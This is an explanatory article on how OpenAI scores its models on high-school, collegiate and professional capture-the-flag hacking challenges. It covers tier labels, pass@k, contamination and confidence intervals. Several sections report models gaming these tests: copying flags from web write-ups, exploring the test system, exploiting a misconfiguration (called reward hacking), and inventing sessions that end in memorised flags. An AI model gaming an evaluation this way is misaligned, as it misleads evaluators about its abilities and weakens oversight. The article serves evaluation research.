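# OpenAI's high-school, collegiate and professional capture-the-flag results, from o1 to the GPT-5 models

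## How OpenAI tests models for hacking ability

OpenAI tests its models for hacking ability before releasing them. Since 2024, one of its regular tests has been a set of capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises taken from human hacking competitions. OpenAI sorts the challenges into high-school, collegiate and professional tiers and reports the share that a model solves. It uses the result, along with other evidence, to judge whether the model could make serious cyberattacks easier and therefore needs special safeguards.

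OpenAI reports these results in system cards, the documents it publishes with its models to describe their safety tests and risk ratings. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), for instance, covers the model's training data, the findings of more than 100 outside testers, the model's refusals of harmful requests, and tests for dangerous capabilities, including two paragraphs and a chart on hacking.

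OpenAI picks the challenges, runs the tests and reports the results in its own system cards. The individual challenges are public, but OpenAI has not published its selection, so outsiders cannot rerun the test to check the scores. In the card for o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI (2024) also cautioned that the versions in public use might score slightly differently from the versions it tested.

### Capture-the-flag challenges

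A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a hacking exercise in which participants try to recover a piece of text, the flag, hidden inside a deliberately vulnerable system. People do these challenges for sport and for training. The AI company Anthropic, which enters its own models in CTF contests, says they range from beginner events for high-school students to expert competitions with large cash prizes.

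In an invented example, the challenge is a bakery's website. Customers can download their receipts from web addresses that end in a file name, such as receipt-1042.pdf. A player types in a different file name and discovers that the server will return any file, including one that contains the administrator's password. The player logs in as the administrator, opens the private orders page, finds the line "flag{never_trust_a_file_name}", and submits it to score the point.

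A program can grade each attempt by comparing the submitted flag with the right answer, so no expert has to judge the quality of the attack. But this grading is crude, because a player who found the password and then got stuck scores the same as one who never got past the front page. The flag also doesn't show whether the player followed the intended route or stumbled on a shortcut.

OpenAI draws its challenges from five categories, which it described in much the same words from 2024 to 2026:

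- Web application exploitation ("web"). The flag sits on a machine running vulnerable software, and the player attacks that software over a network. The bakery belongs here.
- Reverse engineering ("rev"). The player receives a program and has to take it apart to find the weakness that leads to the flag.
- Binary and network exploitation ("pwn", hackers' slang for taking control of something). A program is already running, and the player looks for inputs that will make it misbehave and give up the flag.
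- Cryptography ("crypto"). The player receives the flag in encrypted form, or faces a remote system that uses cryptography to guard it.
- Miscellaneous ("misc"). These range from general puzzles to advanced security techniques.

The categories require different skills. Breaking a badly designed cipher is mostly mathematics, while a web challenge may depend on patiently testing forms and URLs. Each tier's score combines all the categories into a single percentage, so two models with the same score may have solved different challenges.

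### The test setting

A language model only produces text, so OpenAI has to connect it to a computer. In the 2024 tests, this was a machine running Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with security tools such as network scanners. The machine was "headless", meaning it had no graphical desktop and took only typed commands. A program called a harness runs each command the model writes and returns the machine's output, which the model reads before writing its next command. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes essentially the same setup, but refers to a "Linux box" without naming Kali.

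In the bakery challenge, a model might first request the home page, then a receipt, then a file it should not be able to see. It would continue until it found the flag or reached its length limit. Each complete attempt at a challenge is called a rollout. OpenAI gives a model several rollouts per challenge and usually counts the challenge as solved if at least one succeeds.

A model's results can depend a good deal on the limits it works under. GPT-4o had up to 30 rounds of tool use in each attempt, and OpenAI doubled this to 60 for o1-preview and o1-mini. A model is also limited by its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. OpenAI noted that GPT-4o sometimes filled its window by printing large files. Such a failure partly reflects hacking skill and partly how well the model manages its context, and a better harness might have prevented it by trimming the output.

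Elicitation means bringing out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, time and extra training. There is good reason to think that it affects results. In 2024, METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, examined the o1 models on multi-step computer tasks other than OpenAI's hacking challenges. OpenAI reported that METR saw substantial gains after only a little work on the software around the models, and could not confidently put an upper limit on what they could do. The setting was similar to that of the hacking challenges, with a model issuing commands to a machine and reacting to the output.

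OpenAI trains the models it releases to refuse some requests for help with hacking, and a model that refuses a challenge gets the same score as one that cannot solve it. OpenAI therefore also tests research versions without the final safety training, which it called "pre-mitigation" models in 2024 and later "helpful-only" models. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the aim is to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI still treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability, since better tools and prompts may turn up after release.

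### The Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards a model needs. It covers several dangers, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. The policy has had two versions, and their cybersecurity levels differ enough that readers need to know which version a rating comes from to understand it.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about. A hardened target is a system whose owners have taken serious steps to protect it.

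OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out four levels. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, kept the top two and reworded them.

| Level | First version, December 2023 | Second version, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model helps attackers only with non-programming work such as translation, and cannot carry out parts of an attack in any meaningful way. | Dropped |
| Medium | The model makes human operators much more productive at key tasks, for example by more than halving the time they take. | Dropped |
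| High | With tools, the model finds and demonstrates high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan. | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. |
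| Critical | With tools, the model develops zero-day exploits of every severity across all software projects without human help, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal. | As before, except that the zero-day exploits need only work in "many hardened real-world critical systems". |

The High level matters most for the history of these tests. The 2025 wording shifts the focus from the sophistication of a single exploit to the scale of what an attacker could do. A model could qualify by finding ordinary flaws, provided that it found and exploited useful ones automatically and so removed a bottleneck that now limits attackers. Capture-the-flag scores show whether a model can find and exploit a weakness planted for the test, but they give little evidence of whether it could run an entire operation against a company that is defending itself.

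In the 2023 version, OpenAI gave the example of a contest that would measure how much ChatGPT raised human participants' scores. That fits the old Medium level well, which was about making human operators faster. In the tests OpenAI later reported, the model plays alone. These tests measure more cleanly what the model can do by itself, but they give only indirect evidence of how much it would speed up a professional.

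The rules for release changed along with the levels. The first version allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or below, and to continue developing it only if that risk was High or below. The second allows OpenAI to release a model with High capability once it judges that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development as well.

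Fortune (2025) slightly overstated this change when it presented it as a loosening. It reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release anything above medium risk, and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate protections. The old limit applied to the risk left over after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a model with High capability if, say, restricting it to trusted users brought the remaining risk down to Medium. Still, the new rule replaces a named ceiling on the remaining risk with a judgement that the safeguards are good enough.

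Until early 2025, a system card could rate a model Low or Medium for cybersecurity. In the April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under the new version of its framework, OpenAI reported only that the models did not reach High. A model could therefore improve a great deal and still get the same result as a much weaker one. OpenAI said it removed Low and Medium because they had played no operational part in its work.

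The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee drawn from different parts of OpenAI, reviews the evidence. Under the 2025 procedure, staff compile the test results in a report, and the group then has three main options. It can find that a model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as expert testing by hand. OpenAI sets some scores in advance as indicator thresholds, signs that a model may have reached a risk level, but no capture-the-flag percentage triggers a rating automatically. The group also weighs other evidence, including how trustworthy the tests are.

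The group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision and can reject its recommendations. A committee of the board oversees the process. These checks are all internal, although OpenAI says the group may seek independent expert opinions.

The 2025 thresholds were still in use in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the framework would change, partly because models had become risky to train and test even inside the company. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) applied the existing definition of Critical to Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at that level.

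### GPT-4o and the models after it

OpenAI ran an earlier version of this test on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that handles text, images and sound. The August 2024 system card reports 172 challenges from high-school, collegiate and professional competitions. They covered four of the five categories used in later tests, leaving out the miscellaneous one. With ten attempts at each challenge, GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school challenges, 0% of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones. That 1% is at most two challenges, since there were only 172 across all three levels.

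OpenAI also reported that the model often began with a reasonable strategy and could correct mistakes in its code. When the first strategy failed, however, it frequently did not try another, or it missed the key insight needed to solve the challenge. Sometimes it had the right idea but carried it out badly. The Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating of Low for cybersecurity. GPT-4o was rated Medium overall only because the overall rating was set by the highest-rated category, persuasion.

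GPT-4o's percentages are best treated as a rough baseline, because OpenAI tested o1-preview differently a month later. It gave o1-preview twelve attempts instead of ten and twice as many rounds of tool use, and it included the fifth category. These changes could explain some of any difference between the two models' published scores.

The main models that followed, by the month of their system cards, were:

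- September 2024: o1-preview and o1-mini, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering
- December 2024: o1, the full version
- January 2025: o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model
- February 2025: deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and GPT-4.5, a general-purpose model
- April 2025: o3 and o4-mini
- July 2025: ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf
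- August 2025: GPT-5
- November 2025: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version for long programming tasks
- December 2025: GPT-5.2-Codex
- February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex
- March 2026: GPT-5.4 Thinking

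## What separates the three tiers

According to OpenAI's *deep research system card*, from February 2025, the company's in-house cybersecurity expert decides by hand whether each capture-the-flag challenge requires high-school, collegiate or professional knowledge and skills. The labels refer to people who enter hacking contests, so a high-school challenge is one for teenagers who practise hacking, and most adults would probably fail it.

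It is less clear how OpenAI assigned the labels in 2024. Its cards from that year mention the expert only as the judge of a separate requirement about exploitation. They refer to "high school, collegiate, and professional CTFs", which could mean that each challenge took the level of the contest it came from. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, names three of the contests (CSAW, SEKAI and GoogleCTF) and mentions an "uncategorized" set of challenges outside the three tiers.

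The exploitation requirement sets a minimum for the collegiate and professional tiers. A solution must chain two or more exploitation steps, and a player must not be able to solve the challenge by copying textbook examples. The bakery challenge has two steps, reading a private file and logging in with the password inside, but it would probably fail the second condition because changing a file name in a web address is a standard beginner's trick.

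MOTP, a real challenge, gives an idea of what OpenAI is asking for. It comes from *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of 40 professional-level challenges for testing AI models. The player receives a website's source code, which contains the administrator's name and password. The site also requires one-time codes, so the password alone isn't enough. The player has to notice that the site compares the codes carelessly and will accept the value "true" in place of the right number.

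The same minimum applies to both upper tiers, so only the expert's judgement separates a collegiate challenge from a professional one. OpenAI's system cards contain no criteria for that judgement and don't mention a second expert checking the labels.

### The high-school tier

OpenAI's description of the high-school tier changed twice:

- **September 2024 to January 2025.** In a footnote to the card for o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI said that it had waived the exploitation requirement for the high-school challenges, and that this subset "is not used in any risk evaluations". The same footnote appears in OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) and OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*.
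- **February to early August 2025.** OpenAI now said that it applied the requirement to all the collegiate and professional challenges and "most of" the high-school ones. This wording runs from the deep research card through OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* card to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download.
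- **August 2025.** In OpenAI's *GPT-5* card, the requirement covers the collegiate and professional challenges, with no mention of the high-school ones.

The challenges themselves barely changed when the rules first appeared to tighten. In the deep research card, OpenAI said that it had updated fewer than 10% of its challenges over time, to fix startup problems and other bugs, and that o3-mini's results already reflected the updates. The footnote in the o3-mini card and the "most of" wording a few weeks later therefore seem to describe nearly the same collection. Both descriptions can be accurate if OpenAI never required chained exploits at the high-school level but most of those challenges happened to involve them. OpenAI kept the "most of" wording when it replaced the collection in July 2025.

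The second change may have happened because OpenAI was phasing out the high-school results. Its commentary in the GPT-5 card covers only the collegiate and professional results, although the overview table still mentions high-school challenges. By December 2025, the contents page of the GPT-5.2-Codex card listed only a professional test.

The high-school score was probably never more than background in OpenAI's risk ratings. Until at least January 2025, OpenAI excluded it from those ratings in the footnote about risk evaluations, so even a steep rise in the score could not have moved a model from Low to Medium. OpenAI then dropped the footnote but did not announce that the tier now counted. In the deep research card, it listed the scores for all three tiers and concluded that the model met its indicator threshold for Medium, without saying which tier or tiers the threshold applied to. Two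 months later, its verdict on o3 and o4-mini referred to the professional challenges by name.

Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss for hacking to find out how dangerous it could become if an attacker did the same. They trained it on the easier challenges (high-school, collegiate and uncategorized) and kept the professional ones for the final test.

### Unpublished tier sizes

OpenAI's system cards don't give the number of challenges in each tier. The GPT-4o card doesn't split its total of 172 by tier, and the later cards give only "over a hundred" or "over 100". The cards also don't list the challenges or report how many people solved them or how long they took.

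A change in score means less in a small tier than in a large one, because each challenge counts for more. One extra success raises the score by 5 percentage points in a tier of 20 challenges, but by only 1.25 points in a tier of 80. A rise from 40% to 50% would therefore take two more successes in the smaller tier and eight in the larger, so a single lucky solution would explain half of the first rise but only an eighth of the second.

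Readers can't work out the number of challenges in each tier from the scores. In September 2024, OpenAI reported professional scores of 2.5% for o1-preview and 3.9% for o1-mini. If each score were simply the number of challenges solved divided by the number in the tier, one tier size should produce both figures, but no size up to 172 does. In a tier of 40, for example, one success gives 2.5% and two give 5%, so 3.9% is impossible. OpenAI may have averaged over repeated attempts, or some challenges may have failed to run for one of the models.

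OpenAI gives more detail about other tests in the same documents. The GPT-5 card reports that in independent testing by Pattern Labs, a security company, GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI gives the number of questions, 108, and the scores of 19 scientists with PhDs who answered them.

The hacking tiers have no such human comparison, as Wallace and colleagues state. They would expect a cybersecurity professional to solve most of the challenges, but this is an informed guess about the challenges as a whole. A score of 60% on the professional tier therefore doesn't mean that a model matched 60% of professionals or did 60% as well as one, since an average professional might score 50% or 95% on the same challenges.

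### When models did better on the harder tier

If the labels rank difficulty, a model should solve a larger share of the collegiate challenges than of the professional ones. OpenAI's first reasoning models did the opposite:

| Model, September 2024 | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, near-final version | 0% | 2.5% |
| o1-preview, final version | 0% | 7.3% |
| o1-mini | 0% | 3.9% |

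GPT-4o had shown a fainter version of the same pattern a month earlier, with 0% and 1%.

OpenAI gave two reasons in a footnote to the o1-preview card: the professional tier was much larger, and its challenges were more varied. It added that most of the models' solutions were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. One challenge was meant to require an advanced Python technique, but a model solved it with a simple one. The public solution guides show only the advanced technique.

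A larger tier makes a score of exactly zero less likely, though it does not by itself produce a higher percentage, because each success counts for less. Suppose the collegiate tier had 20 challenges, each exactly as hard for the model as a professional one. The near-final o1-preview, with a 2.5% chance of solving each, would fail all 20 about 60% of the time (0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.60), and the final version, with a 7.3% chance, would do so about 22% of the time. Luck could then easily explain the reversal. With 60 collegiate challenges, the final version would score zero only about 1% of the time, and luck would be a poor explanation. Readers outside OpenAI cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

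The shortcuts are a more serious problem for the labels. An expert who reads a challenge and its published solution rates the difficulty of the intended route, but a model can solve the challenge by any route that works. If the easiest route is much simpler than the intended one, a professional challenge may require only high-school skills. The more varied a tier is, the more likely it is to contain such a gap.

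Three months later, the order reversed. In the o1 card, OpenAI reported new o1-preview scores of 25% on the collegiate tier and 16% on the professional tier, and attributed the differences from its earlier figures to an updated evaluation method. Since the same model's collegiate score rose from zero when the testing changed, the original zero seems like weak evidence of how hard the collegiate challenges were.

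Later results mostly support the order of difficulty that the labels imply. Every model scored highest on the high-school tier. o1 and o3-mini each scored the same on the collegiate and professional tiers, but every model from deep research and GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to o3 and o4-mini in April did better on the collegiate tier. The gap between those two tiers varied a great deal. o3-mini solved 21% of the challenges in each, while GPT-4.5 solved 16% of the collegiate challenges and only 2% of the professional ones.

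The mix of challenge types in each tier may account for some of this variation. A model that is unusually good at cryptography would do well on any tier with many cryptography challenges. OpenAI replaced its collection in July 2025 and said the new one balanced challenge types across the difficulty levels, which should make comparisons between tiers fairer than in 2024.

### Measuring difficulty by human solve times

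Another way to rank challenges is by how long people took to solve them. Zhang and colleagues use the "first solve time", which is how long the first human team took to solve a challenge in the original contest. All 40 of their challenges come from professional-level contests, but the times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, so challenges with the same label can differ in solve time by a factor of almost 750.

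The levels also overlap. Zhang and colleagues compared Cybench, their collection of challenges, with one drawn from the CSAW contest, which the UK's AI Safety Institute had rated as university level. One of the CSAW challenges with the highest difficulty rating seemed about as hard as a Cybench challenge that took the first team to solve it 45 minutes. On this measure, some university-level challenges are far harder than the easiest professional ones.

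Human solve times predicted the results of 2024's models well. Zhang and colleagues gave eight models, including o1-preview, one attempt at each challenge without hints. At least one model solved 73% of the challenges that people had first solved in 11 minutes or less, and no model solved any that had taken people longer. o1-preview solved 10% of all the challenges. The 11-minute cutoff shows roughly where the models' ability ran out, which a tier score can't show.

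Zhang and colleagues criticise other collections for relying on subjective point values that organisers chose before anyone had tried the challenges. OpenAI's labels are open to a similar objection, although its expert had more information. For the deep research and GPT-4.5 tests, OpenAI required each challenge to come with at least a rough solution guide or script, so the expert could see how much work the intended solution took. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on estimating how long tasks take people, treats labels more cautiously. It asks a language model to guess solve times for Cybench challenges and supplies each challenge's difficulty label, but warns that the label "may not reflect actual time required".

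Solve times also have faults. They record the fastest team in the contest, so an ordinary professional would usually need longer. Contests also attract different competitors, and Zhang and colleagues caution against directly comparing times from different events. The solution guides suggest that the human competitors missed the Python shortcut too. If they did, solve times would have made the challenge look as hard as it did to the expert.

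OpenAI's tiers allow a fair comparison between two models that attempted the same challenges under the same conditions, and they roughly show the level at which a model starts to struggle. They can't show that a model has become twice as capable, or that it matches a human professional. With solve times, a tester can instead report that a model handles problems that took the fastest team up to, for example, an hour, and can track how that limit changes between models.

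OpenAI could combine the two for at least part of its collection, because some of its challenges also appear in Cybench, which publishes solve times. Wallace and colleagues removed a few such challenges before using Cybench in their own experiment.

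## What a solve rate counts: repeated attempts, shortcuts and looked-up answers

OpenAI counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of several attempts, so a model's score depends partly on how many attempts it gets. A model can also get the right flag without hacking anything, by finding the answer on the web, remembering it from training, or stumbling on a fault in the test.

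### One attempt or twelve

Pass@1 is the share of challenges a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@12 is the share it solves at least once in twelve attempts. The two can differ widely because a language model generates text partly at random, so it may try different approaches on different attempts.

Suppose that a model has the same chance p of success on every attempt, and that the attempts don't influence each other. It fails all twelve with probability (1 − p)¹², so its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹²:

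| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in twelve |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 20% | 93% |
| 50% | more than 99.9% |

Pass@12 rises steeply as a weak model improves but hardly moves once the model is fairly good. If a model's chance of solving each challenge in a tier rose from 5% to 20% per attempt, its pass@12 would double, from 46% to 93%. A further rise from 20% to 50% would add only 7 points, even though the model would go from failing four attempts in five to failing half of them.

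The measure comes from research on models that write code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 short programming problems. One version solved 37.7% of them with one attempt per problem and 77.5% with 100.

Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that knows the right answers pick the best of k attempts. A programmer with an AI assistant has no such oracle and must work out which suggestion is correct. An attacker often doesn't need one, because a successful break-in tends to be obvious to them. But failed attempts against a real company can alert its defenders, whereas a model in OpenAI's tests can fail eleven times without penalty.

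### OpenAI's sixteen rollouts

A tester could run exactly twelve attempts at each challenge and check for a success, but the result would vary a good deal from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead run a larger number of attempts, n, count the successes, c, and calculate for each challenge:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here k is the number of attempts allowed, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, include at least one success. The pass@k score is the average of this chance over all the challenges.

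In the deep research system card, OpenAI said that it ran 16 rollouts per challenge and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". It used the same words for o3 and o4-mini. The phrase could describe two methods, and the system cards don't settle which one OpenAI used. Suppose a model solved a challenge once in 16 attempts. There are 1,820 ways to choose 12 of those attempts, and 455 of them leave out the success, so the standard formula gives 1 − 455/1,820, or 75%. If OpenAI literally chose the "best" 12 attempts, they would always include the success, and the score would be 100%, the same as pass@16.

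The choice of method matters only for challenges that the model rarely solves. With two successes in 16 attempts, the standard formula gives 95%, and with three it gives more than 99%. If a tier had 40 challenges and the model solved eight exactly once, those eight would add 20 percentage points to the tier's score under the literal method and 15 under the standard one.

The number of attempts could still affect comparisons between models. OpenAI (2025) gave o3-mini twelve attempts at each challenge, as it had o1-preview and o1-mini. If it then counted a challenge as solved when a later model succeeded in any of 16 attempts, a challenge that a model had a 5% chance of solving on each attempt would count as solved 56% of the time instead of 46%, so scores would have risen slightly without any gain in skill.

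Comparing pass@1 with pass@12 also shows whether a model does about equally well on all the challenges. With web browsing, deep research solved 29.6% of the professional challenges in a single attempt and 70% within twelve. A 29.6% chance on every challenge would have given more than 98% within twelve attempts, so its successes must have been concentrated in some of the challenges. If it had no chance on the 30% it failed, its success rate per attempt on the rest averaged about 42%.

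### Answers found on the web

Some of those successes came from the web. OpenAI's challenges are public, and players often post write-ups, which explain how they solved a challenge and may include the flag itself. OpenAI examined deep research's attempts and found many in which the model had read crucial steps, or the whole flag, in a write-up of the same challenge. It calls this contamination, because the score no longer measures the skill that the test is for. It removed the contaminated attempts and calculated pass@1 again:

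| Tier | Pass@1 with browsing, all attempts | Pass@1 with browsing, contaminated attempts removed |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

OpenAI used pass@1 here because some challenges had fewer than twelve attempts left after the removal. The corrected scores were within the margin of error of the same model's scores without browsing. OpenAI concluded that browsing may not have made the model a meaningfully better hacker, and that most of the improvement came from contamination.

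About half of the professional successes, or more, probably involved a hint or flag from the web. A pass@1 of 29.6% means 296 successes in 1,000 attempts. If OpenAI removed only successes, it would have had to remove about 145 to bring the rate down to 17.7%, leaving 151 successes in 855 attempts. If it also removed some failed attempts, it must have removed even more successes. This rough calculation treats all the attempts as one pool, and the true share could differ if OpenAI averaged challenge by challenge.

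In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) report a similar effect. When they added web search to an AI agent, its score on a public benchmark rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag directly from an outside source.

The corrected scores aren't a perfect measure of what deep research could do alone, though, because a model that looks up an answer might have been able to work it out. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models with web access on 23 medium-difficulty challenges from Cybench, the public collection by Zhang and colleagues. With no instructions about cheating, GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges, but in eight of them it had searched for the answer on the web or in the test system. When the researchers told it to solve the challenges legitimately, it passed eleven, nine of them cleanly.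 Throwing out the contaminated attempts from the first run would have left it with two successes, far fewer than the nine it achieved cleanly under the second set of instructions.

The correction can also make the score too high. If a model searches for write-ups mainly when it is stuck, removing those attempts leaves a larger share of attempts at easier challenges.

Estimates of how often models cheat in this way vary widely. Across all 22 models, Kouremetis and colleagues found cheating in 37.1% of the passes when they gave no instructions against it. The average model passed 41.5% of the challenges, but only 26.1% without cheating. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, searched its old Cybench logs and found only four such cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the work for CAISI, put this at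 0.3% of the logs and described it as a lower bound.

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their broader definition of cheating, which includes exploring the test system, and partly to the lack of any instruction not to cheat. The share of tasks on which models tried to cheat fell from 33.0% to 18.6% when models were simply asked to solve the challenge legitimately, and to 8.5% when they were threatened with automatic failure.

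To keep models from looking up the answers, OpenAI plotted only results without browsing for o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. Removing the browser would not be enough if the model could still reach the internet from the command line, which is how GPT-5 and o3 found write-ups in CAISI's tests. When OpenAI turned off browsing for deep research, it downloaded the software the challenges needed in advance and checked that every challenge was still solvable, which suggests that it also cut the test machine off from the internet. OpenAI also said it was working on blocking sites with answers and building new tests whose solutions had never been online.

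### Solutions remembered from training

Even without internet access, a model may have seen write-ups of the challenges in its training data, because OpenAI chose public challenges, most of them old enough for players to have discussed online. CAISI treats this as a separate problem from looking up answers during a test. Earlier exposure in training is harder to detect because the log contains no visit to a web page.

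Training on write-ups can raise scores. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a project that trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, on 6,188 write-ups of 4,610 challenges. The model improved by 13.1 percentage points across three capture-the-flag benchmarks. The gain could reflect better hacking skills, memory of particular challenges, or both.

Lee and colleagues looked for signs that models had memorized published solutions. They ran GPT-4.1 and two models from other companies on 180 challenges from 2017 to 2023, and then in five live competitions in 2025, before anyone could have published solutions. The models solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. The new challenges may have been harder, and the researchers could compare difficulty only through ratings of whole competitions.

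In a second experiment, two of the models were told to use no "pre-trained knowledge" of the task and rely on their own reasoning. Solved challenges fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a 29% drop. But that instruction might also discourage a model from using ordinary security knowledge, so memory of the challenges may not explain the whole drop.

In *AICrypto* (2025), however, models tended to do worse on the 85 challenges that had official solutions online than on the 65 that did not. This is only weak evidence against a large effect from memory, since the two groups may have differed in difficulty, and players may have posted write-ups of challenges that had no official solution.

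Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, rewrote the code of 16 public challenges without changing the underlying weakness. The models still succeeded at least 88% of the time when the researchers added one kind of redundant code, such as loops that never run, which suggests that the models were not only recognising familiar code. Success fell to 64% with four kinds of additions combined, and below 30% with a tool that encrypts and compresses parts of the program. The researchers attribute these falls to the more sophisticated tool use that the disguised programs required. However, the method of attack was the same in every version, so a model that remembered the method could still have used it.

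Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, tried to trace the source of 1,056 flags that six models, including GPT-5.5, had recovered on four public benchmarks. They reconstructed the logs of those attempts and judged that in nine cases the model had recalled the flag from training or other prior exposure. In one attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to examine, called the challenge "well-known", and produced the flag anyway. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes similar behaviour in an earlier study, where models wrote out an entire imaginary session with the test machine, including its replies, and sometimes ended with a flag they had memorised.

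Nine out of 1,056 is less than 1%, so outright recall of flags seems rare. But if a model remembers how to solve a challenge and then carries out the attack, its log looks like that of a model that worked out the solution itself. None of these studies tested OpenAI's own selection of challenges.

Some of the improvement between two OpenAI models on the same challenges might also come from memory. A newer model has usually trained on more recent web pages, which may include write-ups of those challenges published after its predecessor's training ended.

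### Unintended solutions

Models also find flags by routes the organisers didn't plan, as when a simple technique solved the Python challenge. This is still hacking, because a human player would score the point and a real attacker would also take the easiest way in.

In another case, a bug made a challenge impossible to solve as intended, and a research version of o1-preview got the flag by exploiting a misconfiguration in the test system. OpenAI called this "reward hacking", meaning the model reached its goal in an easier way than the designers had planned. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it examined for such behaviour sometimes tried out-of-bounds routes to a flag. AISI says it checks transcripts by hand before publishing scores.

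Often the challenge left the flag in plain view. CAISI discovered that the solution to one of its Cybench challenges had accidentally been left in a configuration file, where models had found it. Milner and colleagues saw evidence of an actual attack in the logs for 72.9% of the flags they audited. Human reviewers confirmed that the model had worked out another 10.9% by reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. In 151 of those cases the challenge had exposed the flag directly, and in 17 the model had recalled it or looked it up.

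The unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on the CTFTiny benchmark to 31.0% on Cybench. AI judges made most of these classifications, with some errors. When security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 cases, they agreed with the judges on 93.5% of the solutions labelled genuine and 86.7% of the flags labelled as appearing without a demonstrated attack.

When Milner and colleagues counted only flags obtained through an attack, every model's score fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%. Although the drops were similar, they changed the ranking of the models. If the same is true of OpenAI's challenges, a large gap between two of its models is probably real even though both scores are too high, but a small gap could disappear or reverse.

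Lucky guesses seem to add very little to solve rates. CAISI found that models often guessed at Cybench flags, sometimes by combining words from the challenge description, but the guesses were never right.

### Confidence intervals

Even without shortcuts, a score depends partly on luck. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI said it calculates 95% confidence intervals for pass@1 with the bootstrap, a method that treats the recorded attempts as a stand-in for all the attempts the model might have made. A program randomly draws as many attempts for each challenge as were recorded, allowing repeats, and then recalculates the score. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval.

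OpenAI calculates its confidence intervals by resampling the attempts while keeping the challenges fixed, and it warns that this can make the intervals too narrow. Suppose a tier had 40 challenges, and a model always solved 20 of them and never solved the other 20. Every resample would give exactly 50%, so the interval would have zero width. But another 40 challenges of the same kind might include more or fewer that the model can solve. Resampling the challenges too would give an interval of roughly 35% to 65%.

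Challenges that a model has never solved pose a similar problem. If it fails all twelve attempts, every redraw contains only failures, so the estimated chance of success is always zero. But a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail twelve times in a row 54% of the time. OpenAI gives the same warning about pass rates near 0% or 100% when there are few attempts.

These intervals are more useful for comparing two models on the same challenges than for predicting how either would do on different ones. OpenAI describes them only for pass@1, but its main capture-the-flag scores are pass@12, so readers have no published interval for judging whether a rise of a few points in those scores could be luck.

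### Why OpenAI calls its scores lower bounds

OpenAI calls its scores lower bounds because better elicitation might raise the same model's scores, not because they are the lower ends of confidence intervals.

OpenAI's own work shows why this is plausible. It adjusted the settings and tools by hand for one research version of deep research, to improve its results without browsing, but not for the other models. Chen and colleagues found that a small version of Codex got its best pass@1 with little randomness in its answers and its best pass@100 with much more, because a varied set of attempts is more likely to include a correct one. The settings that give the highest pass@12 may therefore differ from those that give the highest pass@1.

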